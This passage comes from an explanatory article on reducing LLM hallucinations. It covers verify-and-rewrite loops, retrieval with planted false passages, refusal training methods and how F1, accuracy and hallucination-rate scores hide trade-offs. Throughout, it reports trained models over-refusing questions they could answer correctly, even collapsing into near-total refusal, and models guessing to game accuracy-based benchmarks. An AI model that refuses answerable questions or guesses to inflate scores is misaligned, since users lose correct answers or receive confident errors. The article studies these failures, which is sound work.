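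Even the better result may be slightly overstated, because Yan and colleagues tried six ways of combining the attention weights into a score and reported the best one for each model, chosen on the same data. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether each sentence was faithful. The paper counts partly supported sentences as unfaithful, so some of the 492 unfaithful sentences will have contained true information.

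### Rewriting refuted claims

A system can also try to correct a claim instead of deleting it. In a verify-and-rewrite loop, one model compares each claim with reference documents, and another rewrites any claim that the documents seem to contradict. Turning a false claim into a true one raises both precision and recall, but the rewrite can also make a true claim false, which lowers both.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured both effects in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and checked each against five passages retrieved from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of four retrieval methods, which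 gave 1,920 final answers.

Masimov and colleagues note that most evaluations of such systems rely on the verifier's judgements. They instead checked all 606 claims that the verifier refuted in the first round. Only 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guidelines and the verifier was wrong. The other 87 followed a different source or another version of the guidelines.

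Many of the 606 were repeats, so the paper also traces what happened to 160 distinct claims. The table leaves out 26 that followed other sources or versions.

| Outcome after rewriting | 59 real hallucinations | 75 wrongly refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to something easier to defend | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
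| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Mixed across runs | 2 | 5 |

The loop corrected 38 hallucinations and turned 15 sound claims into errors. It also weakened 17 sound claims until they passed the verifier. A weakened claim may still be true, so a count of right and wrong claims doesn't show this loss, but a doctor who needed an exact threshold or the strength of a recommendation would notice it.

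The headline result, that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, counts only errors in claims the verifier was still refuting at the end. To estimate how many accepted claims were wrong, a physician reviewed 100 of them without knowing the models' verdicts. After weighting, Masimov and colleagues put the error rate among accepted claims at 3.2%, with a confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Across all 14,274 accepted claims, that rate implies about 450 errors, or roughly one for every four answers, so the 1.7% is probably a large underestimate of how many answers contain a mistake. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the paper did count in the final answers.

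A second verifier could prevent some of the mistaken rewrites. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the 606 refuted claims, it agreed with the refutation for 234 of the 284 real hallucinations, but for only 113 of the 235 claims that the first verifier had wrongly refuted. A system that rewrote claims only when both models refuted them would leave about half of the wrongly refuted claims alone, but it would also leave more than a sixth of the detected hallucinations uncorrected.

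### Supplying documents

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, whereas verification uses documents to check an existing answer. When the search finds the necessary fact, retrieval can raise both precision and recall.

The effect on recall can be very large. On a subset of the questions in Setiawan's study, the three small models answered 12.0% correctly from memory and 53% to 73% correctly with the correct passages in the prompt. The change in precision is harder to establish because it depends on how many questions the models attempted from memory, and Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions.

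These gains depend on the passages containing the answer and on the model using them. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a benchmark in Japanese and English, found that many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. Models also sometimes refused when the evidence was sufficient. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 25.9% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 21.3% and the much larger Qwen3-235B in 12.0%. The paper suggests that models with weak reasoning fall back on refusal. That may explain the small Llama model's refusals, but it is less convincing for Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest rate.

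A passage can be on the right subject and still lack the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covers 2018 but contains nothing about fundraising, and the model answers anyway. The paper classifies this error as "abstention failure", separate from cases where a model relies on its own knowledge instead of the documents.

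Relying on that knowledge sometimes gives the right answer. On the Natural Questions items in Setiawan's subset, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.7% correctly from memory. When the prompt contained only irrelevant passages and told the model to use nothing else, it attempted 3.0% of the same questions. When the prompt also included the instruction to refuse, it attempted none. The benchmark counts these refusals as correct because the passages did not support an answer. But when a search fails like this, a user who only wants the fact loses nearly all of the correct answers the model could have given without searching.

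Misleading passages are harder to guard against than missing ones. Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and placed the passage among four irrelevant ones. For example, a passage naming the singer Tami Lynn would name Anne Archer instead. Even with the instruction to refuse, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. The instruction has the models check whether the passages contain enough information, and a well-written false passage appears to.

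One possible defence is to have the model answer again without the passages and refuse if its two answers conflict. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%. But when the passages were correct, the share of questions answered also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%, and the system refused half of the questions that the models had answered correctly with the instruction alone. The models knew few of the answers from memory, so the check often discarded a correct answer from the passages because it conflicted with a wrong one from memory.

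Setiawan also tried a less strict version, in which a separate model checks whether any passage contradicts the remembered answer. It let through 14.0% of misleading passages, almost as few as the stricter version, and refused 31% of the previously correct answers instead of half. A larger model with a more reliable memory might lose fewer correct answers, since a conflict would more often mean that the passage was wrong, but Setiawan tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

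## How training a model to refuse leads to over-refusal

The checks described so far work on a finished model. Developers can also train a model to answer "I don't know" itself, which removes the need for a second answer or a separate checker for every question. But they can teach this only indirectly, through examples or rewards, and the trained model may refuse many questions it could have answered correctly.

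### Teaching refusal by example

The older approach is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make a set of example responses more likely. In R-Tuning, a well-known method from 2024, developers ask the model every question in a training set, replace the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model is wrong, and fine-tune the model on the result. Knowledge probing works in much the same way.

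Researchers decide in different ways what a model doesn't know. R-Tuning asks each question once. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) asks open-ended questions ten times and relabels those where the share of right answers is below a cutoff. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asks each question 256 times and relabels it only if every answer is wrong. All three give each question one of two labels, so with a cutoff of 50%, a question the model gets right four times in ten has the same label as one it always gets wrong.

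Zhu and colleagues measured the loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained on 10,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Four-fifths of these questions were labeled "I don't know", which may itself have encouraged refusal. They tested the model on new TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, a dataset it had not trained on.

| Test questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
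| TriviaQA | 67% → 45% | 33% → 13% | 0% → 41% |
| Natural Questions | 40% → 17% | 60% → 26% | 0% → 57% |

On TriviaQA, precision rose from 67% to 77%, but the model lost about one right answer for each error it avoided. On Natural Questions, precision stayed at 40%. Withholding 57% of the original model's answers at random would have given the same result.

Fine-tuning caused some of the loss even without refusal labels. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same number of questions with all the original answers in place. That version answered 55% of the TriviaQA questions and 21% of the Natural Questions correctly, fewer than the model did before fine-tuning.

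### Conflicting and outdated labels

Zhu and colleagues identify two ways in which the labels cause over-refusal. First, very similar questions can have opposite labels. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of the relabelled questions with those of the questions that kept their answers. Many relabelled questions closely matched a question in the other group, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1.0 means that two representations point in the same direction). Training the model to refuse one question in such a pair will probably also make it more likely to refuse the other.

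To reduce these conflicts, they selected training examples by certainty as well as correctness. They kept the answers the model was most certain of and relabelled the questions where it was least certain. Both models they tested gave more right answers with this method than with ordinary refusal training on both open-ended datasets, but fewer on two multiple-choice ones. Conflicting labels are therefore a plausible cause of over-refusal, but the experiment does not show how much over-refusal they cause.

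The second problem is that labels go out of date. Fine-tuning can help a model answer questions it previously missed, but those questions keep their "I don't know" label. Zhu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, then asking it the remaining questions again. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, measured correctness rose for between 63% and 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%. On TriviaQA, it rose for between 12% and 23% of such questions.

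These figures overstate how many labels had become wrong. Correctness on MMLU is the probability the model assigns to the right option, so a rise from 10% to 11% counts as an improvement even though the model would still usually get the question wrong.

The full method, CRaFT, selects questions by certainty and also drops relabelled ones whose correctness is rising. Zhu and colleagues present it as a remedy for over-refusal, but it produced fewer right answers than ordinary refusal training in seven of eight comparisons. It improved precision by making the model even more cautious. With Llama-3 on TriviaQA, right answers fell from 45.4% to 43.5% and wrong ones from 13.2% to 10.9%.

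Refusal might also spread to questions that share a topic or wording with the relabelled ones. The pairs of very similar questions are consistent with this, but a similarity score cannot distinguish similar topics from similar wording.

### Rewarding right answers, refusals and errors

Reinforcement learning does not need a list of what the model knows. The model attempts each training question, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

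*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

which is above zero only when *p* is above 50%. A model that maximised this reward would therefore answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. In the 1,000-question example, it would answer groups A and B and refuse group C.

TruthRL applies the reward through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same question. If one of eight attempts is right, four are wrong and three are refusals, the average score is about −0.4. A refusal scores 0, which is above that average, so training makes refusals more likely. If five attempts are right, one is wrong and two are refusals, the average is +0.5 and refusals become less likely. Training therefore favours refusals whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold.

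Rewarding accuracy alone produces the opposite failure, a model that refuses too little. If a refusal scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than refusing. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions it answered from memory. The refusal shares are calculated from the other two.

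| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL refused about as often as R-Tuning but gave 11 percentage points more right answers. Compared with the untrained model, it removed well over half of the errors and lost only 1.1 points of right answers. That comparison somewhat understates the loss from refusing, because training for accuracy alone raised the share of right answers to 36.7%, nearly 6 points above TruthRL's. The loss was larger with Qwen2.5-7B, where right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while accuracy-only training would have raised them to 28.6%.

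Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) point out in *Abstain-R1* that reinforcement fine-tuning improves reasoning but can similarly encourage a model to invent missing information when a question has no answer. They trained a small model to refuse such questions and identify what was missing, and report that it still performed well on answerable ones. Reasoning can also make models more cautious, as in Setiawan's experiments, where small models refused slightly more when instructed to reason before deciding.

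### Answer rates that do not follow the reward

If models learned the threshold their reward implies, developers could set a model's caution by changing the score for a refusal. With a refusal score of *r*, answering is worthwhile only when 2*p* − 1 > *r*, which means the probability of being correct, *p*, must exceed (1 + *r*)/2. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with refusal scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. They tested each on three datasets.

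In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of TriviaQA questions. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure subjects. Its answer rate rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for refusing increased, when it should have fallen.

With a refusal score of +0.5, a model should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, so no more than about a quarter of its answers should be wrong. The error rate was higher than that in six of the nine combinations, so the models were answering questions that they should have learned from the reward to refuse. Their stable answer rates therefore don't seem reasonable, as they would be if the models were nearly always less than 25% or more than 75% likely to be right.

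Zhang and colleagues say the answer rates of trained models collapse into "a narrow, conservative range". The range was narrow for each model on a given dataset, but rates overall ran from 19% to 92%, so they were not always conservative. Zhang and colleagues also say, citing Wu and colleagues, that it is difficult to change a trained model's answer rate through its prompt.

Other experiments found that rewards have more influence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the refusal reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models and datasets. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found large effects in *UCPO*, but a developer would struggle to use the results. They scored wrong answers 0 and right answers 1, so their refusal reward of 0.5 is equivalent to TruthRL's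 0. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, calculated from the paper's precision and F1 scores.

| Refusal reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 28.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 16.4% | 12.1% | 71.5% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Adaptive (UCPO) | 45.3% | 29.0% | 25.7% |

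A reward of 0.2 for refusing should make refusal worthwhile only when the model has less than a 20% chance of being right, but the model still lost more than a third of its right answers. During training on mathematics with rewards of 0.5 or more, the refusal rate rose to 100%. With the same fixed rewards, the refusal rate of Qwen3-8B, which is much better at mathematics, stayed close to 0%.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the surge in refusals to the way GRPO combines attempts. If a hard question produces one right answer, seven wrong ones and eight refusals, the average score on TruthRL's scale is about −0.4. The right answer scores 1.4 above that average and each refusal scores 0.4 above it, but the eight refusals together have more than twice the influence of the right answer. Training then makes refusals more common, which leaves fewer right answers to learn from in the next round.

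Their own method, UCPO, compares right and wrong attempts only with one another and sets a separate reward for refusals, which rises when errors are common and falls as refusals become more common. On MATH500, it removed nearly half of the errors while losing almost no right answers. It did less well when Zhang and colleagues used it for training on factual questions. Their UCPO version of Qwen3-8B answered only 17% of Natural Questions but 41% of PopQA, where 72% of its answers were wrong.

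### When refusal spreads to every question

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more extreme collapse. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, measured across 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

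In a control run, Che and colleagues repeated the training but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000. This is direct evidence that refusal learned on hard questions spreads to easy ones, although the experiment varied difficulty rather than topic or phrasing.

According to the paper, the model over-refuses partly because it uses the same parameters for different questions, so a change that makes it refuse hard questions also affects easy ones. A model with a separate parameter for each question would not collapse into refusal. Once the model refuses most questions, the training signal also weakens. If *a* is the probability of answering, the signal for changing it is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 50% but less than 0.01 when *a* is 0.8%. A model that almost never answers therefore gets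 almost no feedback that its answers would have been right.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, typically based on a measure called KL divergence. Che and colleagues prove that the pull of this penalty shrinks by the same factor, so it can't be relied on to prevent the collapse. In a single run, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps and began to recover only after more than 6,000. The average reward can still rise during the collapse, because refusing everything scores zero, which is more than the model scored by answering everything. A developer who tracks only the reward could therefore mistake the collapse for an improvement.

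The same paper suggests why different rewards can produce similar answer rates. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's average by the spread of scores in the group. If a group has one wrong answer and seven refusals, a larger penalty increases the distance and the spread by the same factor, so the penalty's size cancels out. When answers are this rare, every error penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the learned threshold returns to 50%. This may explain part of what Zhang and colleagues observed, but it applies only to questions the model almost always refuses.

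The theory predicts total collapse only when answering everything loses points on average, and Che and colleagues built their training mixtures to meet that condition. They suggest that TruthRL may have avoided collapse because its training data did not meet it. The same may be true of *TIAR* (2026), a later method that adjusts TruthRL's reward to teach refusal of unanswerable questions. Che and colleagues' experiments used only Qwen2.5 models and a forced choice at the first token, so they do not show whether the same collapse occurs in other models or when a model can phrase a refusal freely.

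### Attempts to keep more of the right answers

One way to limit the loss of correct answers is to train a model to check an answer before refusing. Altinisik and colleagues do this with a method called VeriFY. The model answers a question, writes a second question that tests the answer, answers it separately, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question are inconsistent, it refuses. The training examples must include failed checks, so some of them contain false answers. The researchers exclude those answers from the training objective so that the model does not learn to repeat them.

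The table compares this with knowledge probing on TriviaQA. It uses the version of VeriFY that excludes only the false answers.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Right lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% | – |
| | Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% | 0.8 |
| | VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.8% | – |
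| | Knowledge probing | 52.9% | 7.9% | 39.1% | 0.6 |
| | VeriFY | 60.9% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% | – |
| | Knowledge probing | 70.2% | 9.5% | 20.3% | 1.8 |
| | VeriFY | 75.0% | 10.1% | 15.0% | 1.0 |

VeriFY kept more right answers than the other method in every case. Part of its advantage comes from refusing less, since a model's first refusals usually remove the fewest right answers. The comparison is clearest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the two methods left almost the same share of wrong answers but VeriFY's share of right answers was 5 points higher. Even so, VeriFY lost about one right answer for each error it avoided. The original Llama model made fewer errors than the others, so both methods had fewer to remove.

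Che and colleagues propose removing the option to refuse during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold afterwards. The confidence score is 1 minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and right answers earn a separate bonus. Without the bonus, a model could improve its score by becoming less accurate. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence scores 0.76 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% scores 1. With the bonus, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% during training, and its accuracy rose as well.

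*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* also trains a model to estimate its chance of being right and to refuse when the estimate falls below a threshold the user sets. On difficult mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model improved its ratio of right to wrong answers more than GPT-5 did. But this ratio can improve even when the model gives fewer right answers. In the 1,000-question example, refusing group C loses right answers but raises the ratio from 2.3 to 5.4.

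A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned numbers placed before the user's question. Training one leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) trained a soft prompt with about 0.009% as many parameters as the model itself. To prevent over-refusal, the training gives more weight to "I don't know" at first and gradually shifts towards correct answers. It also penalises known false answers and large departures from the original model's behaviour. Siddiqui and colleagues report generally better F-scores than with written instructions, but an F-score alone does not show how many correct answers the model lost with the soft prompt.

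A developer can also train a separate model to decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. They compared it with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B and with a filter based on the original model's own confidence. The table shows TriviaQA results averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, calculated from the paper's coverage and error rates.

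| Method | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
| Learned selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The selector gave about two-thirds more right answers with almost the same number of errors. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the whole gain came from better separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning did not produce consistent gains, but each run used only 504 training questions, too few to rule the approach out. On Natural Questions, the selector scored better than the original filter, but it lost more points to errors than it gained from right answers, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

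## What F1 and other single scores hide

The learned selector scored worse on Natural Questions than a program that refuses everything. That could not have happened under F1, the score SimpleQA uses, because a program that refuses everything gets zero, the lowest possible F1. Any score that combines right answers, errors and refusals in one number implies how many right answers it takes to offset an error. Papers rarely state that number, but a reader can work it out from the formula.

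### The F1 formula

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the SimpleQA paper, Wei and colleagues calculate recall over all questions. If *C* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *A* is coverage, then precision is *C*/*A*, recall is *C*, and

F1 = 2 × (*C*/*A*) × *C* ÷ (*C*/*A* + *C*) = 2*C*/(1 + *A*)

In the 1,000-question example, answering everything gives an F1 of 2 × 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.700, and refusing group C gives 2 × 0.59 ÷ 1.70 = 0.694. Refusing raises precision by 14 points and lowers recall by 11, but F1 falls by less than one point.

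The same pattern appears in the four real models discussed earlier, which Kalai and colleagues tested with a consistency check that refuses when a model's two answers to a question disagree. In the table, the last column comes from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from its rounded shares.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% → 87% | 71% → 61% | 0.714 → 0.718 | 43% → 52% |
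| GPT-5 | 53% → 75% | 49% → 42% | 0.508 → 0.538 | 5% → 28% |
| Grok 4 | 51% → 71% | 49% → 36% | 0.500 → 0.477 | 2% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% → 63% | 37% → 34% | 0.443 → 0.442 | 7% → 14% |

Precision rose and recall fell in all four models. F1 rose clearly for GPT-5 and fell clearly for Grok 4, while the changes for Gemini and Claude are smaller than the rounding error in the shares. The check removed two-thirds of Gemini's errors and a seventh of its right answers, but someone who saw only the F1 column would conclude that it did nothing. Grok lost many right answers, but it went from giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones to giving more than twice as many right as wrong. The same reader would conclude only that the check made Grok worse.

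### The price of an error under F1

Suppose a system has attempted *a* of *N* questions and got *c* right, so that its F1 is 2*c*/(*N* + *a*). If it answers one more question, with a probability *p* of being right, the top of the fraction grows by 2*p* on average and the bottom by 1. That raises the fraction only if 2*p* is larger than the fraction already was. Answering therefore raises F1 only when

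*p* > F1/2

The same rule applies to a batch of refusals. Refusing group C lowers F1 slightly because 36.7% of the withheld answers would have been right, just above the 35% threshold. F1 can hide over-refusal because, if the share had been exactly 35%, the system could have withheld 105 right answers without changing the score.

*Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure* (Lipton, 2014) showed that when a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 it can achieve. The result also applies to SimpleQA, where answering a question corresponds to labelling an item positive. The denominator of recall is the number of items that really are positive in ordinary classification and the number of questions in SimpleQA, and neither total depends on what the system decides.

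The threshold implies a price. If a wrong answer costs *L* right answers (the error price), then answering gains *p* and loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is worthwhile when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). Setting this equal to F1/2 gives

*L* = F1/(2 − F1)

| F1 | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Price of an error, in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.18 |
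| 0.5 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 35% | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.00 |

This explains why the check raised F1 for GPT-5 but lowered it for Grok. At their starting scores, F1 rises only if a model loses less than about a third of a right answer for each error it avoids. With the check, GPT-5 lost 0.23 right answers per error avoided, and Grok lost 0.41.

F1 never penalizes an error by more than it rewards a right answer, which is too little where a mistake does serious harm. If one wrong answer does as much harm as three right answers do good, a right answer should earn one point and an error should lose three. The model in the example then scores −200 if it answers everything, 260 if it refuses group C and 320 if it refuses group B as well. F1 ranks these policies in the reverse order, with scores of 0.700, 0.694 and 0.543.

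### Errors cost least where they are most common

F1 also penalizes wrong answers less as a model gets worse. In an extreme case from the original 2024 SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of the questions correctly, got 19.6% wrong and refused the rest, while GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% correctly and got 90.5% wrong. Their F1 scores were 8.2 and 8.6 out of 100, so the model that gave more than four times as many wrong answers scored slightly higher. At scores this low, it takes more than 20 additional wrong answers to cancel one additional right answer.

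Wei and colleagues illustrate the formula with two hypothetical models. One answers every question and gets 30% right, for an F-score of 30%. The other is right on 80% of the questions it attempts, so it needs to answer only 19% of all questions correctly to reach the same score. On 1,000 questions, the first model gives 700 wrong answers and the second about 48. A user who can't check the answers would surely not consider the two models equal.

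F1 also combines how many questions a model can answer correctly with how well it refuses the ones it can't. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and refuses the rest has perfect precision, but its F1 is only 0.46. A model that answers every question and gets half of them wrong scores higher, at 0.50.

Wei and colleagues discuss the F-score's incentive to guess and credit Adam Kalai with pointing it out. Their appendix proves that a model always improves its expected F-score by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. The proof is correct but understates the incentive, since the threshold is half the model's F1. A model with an F1 of 0.30 improves its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 15% sure.

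Lipton identified a related problem with classifiers. A completely uninformative classifier gets its best F1 by labelling every item positive, which the paper calls undesirable when few items are positive. Similarly, a language model whose confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones maximises F1 by never refusing. If it is right 10% of the time, its F1 is 0.10 when it answers everything and about 0.07 when it refuses half the questions at random.

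Developers who optimise F1 build its trade-off between precision and recall into their systems. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) distinguish two ways to do this. A developer can look for the classifier with the highest F1 on the training data, or can first estimate probabilities and then choose the labels with the highest expected F1. With either method, whether the system should answer a particular question depends on how it does on all the others. The same doubtful answer about a drug dose could be worth giving on a hard test, where F1 is 0.3, but not on an easy one, where it is 0.8, although a mistake would harm the patient just as much.

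### Changing the weights with F-beta

F-beta generalises F1 by giving precision and recall different weights. A value of *β* below 1 favours precision, and a value above 1 favours recall. With the same substitutions as before,

F*β* = (1 + *β*²)*C*/(*β*² + *A*)

and answering one more question raises the score only if its chance of being right exceeds F*β*/(1 + *β*²). The error price is

*L* = F*β*/(1 + *β*² − F*β*)

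which can be at most 1/*β*². With *β* = 0.5, a common choice when precision matters more, an error can cost up to four right answers. In the example, F0.5 is 0.700 for answering everything, 0.776 for refusing group C and 0.731 for refusing group B too. Refusing group C now comes out clearly ahead.

Under F1, an error can never cancel out more than one right answer. F-beta raises that limit when *β* is below 1, but the penalty still depends on the model's own score. Under F0.5, an error cancels out four right answers for a perfect model, three for a model that scores 0.94 and a third of one for a model that scores 0.30. Penalising every model equally would require a different *β* for each, and their scores would then no longer be comparable. Lowering *β* further doesn't solve this, because as *β* approaches zero the score becomes plain precision, which a system can maximise by answering only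 the few questions it is surest of.

### Prices implied by other scores

The table applies several scores to the three policies in the example. The hallucination rate is the AA-Omniscience version, which divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly.

| Score | Answer everything | Refuse C | Refuse B and C | Price of an error, in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (recall) | 70% | 59% | 38% | 0 |
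| F1 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.543 | 0 to 1, depending on the score |
| F0.5 | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.731 | 0 to 4, depending on the score |
| Right minus wrong | 40% | 48% | 36% | 1 |
| Right minus 3 × wrong | −20% | 26% | 32% | 3 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 100% | 27% | 3% | No limit |

Each of the three policies ranks first on at least one of these scores. The underlying answers are the same, so the ranking depends only on how each score weighs wrong answers against refusals. A developer who chooses the score after seeing the results can make almost any amount of refusal look right.

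### Accuracy makes guessing free

Accuracy, the usual leaderboard name for recall, counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a guess has a higher expected score than a refusal if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better strategy on every test that marks each response right or wrong and gives refusals no credit. A refusal always scores zero, and whatever the model believes about the question, at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring one.

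OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will look more accurate than one that declines to answer. F1 reduces this problem, because such a guess raises the score only if the model's F1 is below about 0.5%.

Kalai and colleagues showed the effect on a leaderboard by rerunning SimpleQA on two OpenAI models. Their results differ somewhat from those OpenAI had published for similar models, but the ranking is the same. They then repeated the test, telling the models that only right answers would count and that they should make their best guess.

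| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, standard prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.209 |
| GPT-5-mini, standard prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.234 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 0.203 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 0.220 |

With the standard prompt, the older model, o4-mini, was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was ahead by 1.6 points. o4-mini's lead therefore came from guessing more often, not from better knowledge. For GPT-5-mini, guessing added 5.8 points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, or almost ten errors for every right answer gained. Its refusals were unusually well chosen, but they lowered its accuracy score.

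GPT-5-mini has the higher F1 (calculated here from the shares) in both conditions, and its F1 is higher when it refuses than when it guesses. But under the standard prompt it leads o4-mini by only 0.025, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones shows a much larger gap, with GPT-5-mini at −5% and o4-mini at −56%.

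Accuracy is also by far the most common kind of score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used in four influential leaderboards in mid-2025, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to rate responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help solve the user's problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Answering "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a fair response with a hallucination in it.

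One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also includes a calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual share of right answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure hallucination either. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong and the largest possible error if they are all right, even though it hallucinates only in the first case.

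### Hallucination rates make refusing free

A hallucination rate has the opposite bias, because a system can lower it by refusing more often and isn't penalized for the correct answers it withholds.

The AA-Omniscience rate even falls when a system withholds a right answer, because the refusal makes the denominator larger and leaves the errors unchanged. In the example, refusing group C gives a rate of 110 ÷ 410, or 27%. If the system also refused 100 questions it would certainly have answered correctly, the rate would fall to 110 ÷ 510, or 22%. Jackson and colleagues publish this rate together with accuracy and a combined index, and a reader who sees the rate alone can easily mistake lost answers for improved reliability.

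### Right minus wrong

The simplest alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for each error, which Wei and colleagues recommend because it avoids F1's loophole. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where the evaluator chooses *L*. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, and no model in their 2024 tests achieved this. They describe the choice of penalty as somewhat arbitrary, which is a fair objection to using it in a published ranking, but F1 also penalizes errors implicitly, by an amount that nobody chose.

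AA-Omniscience sets the penalty at 1. Its main score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is

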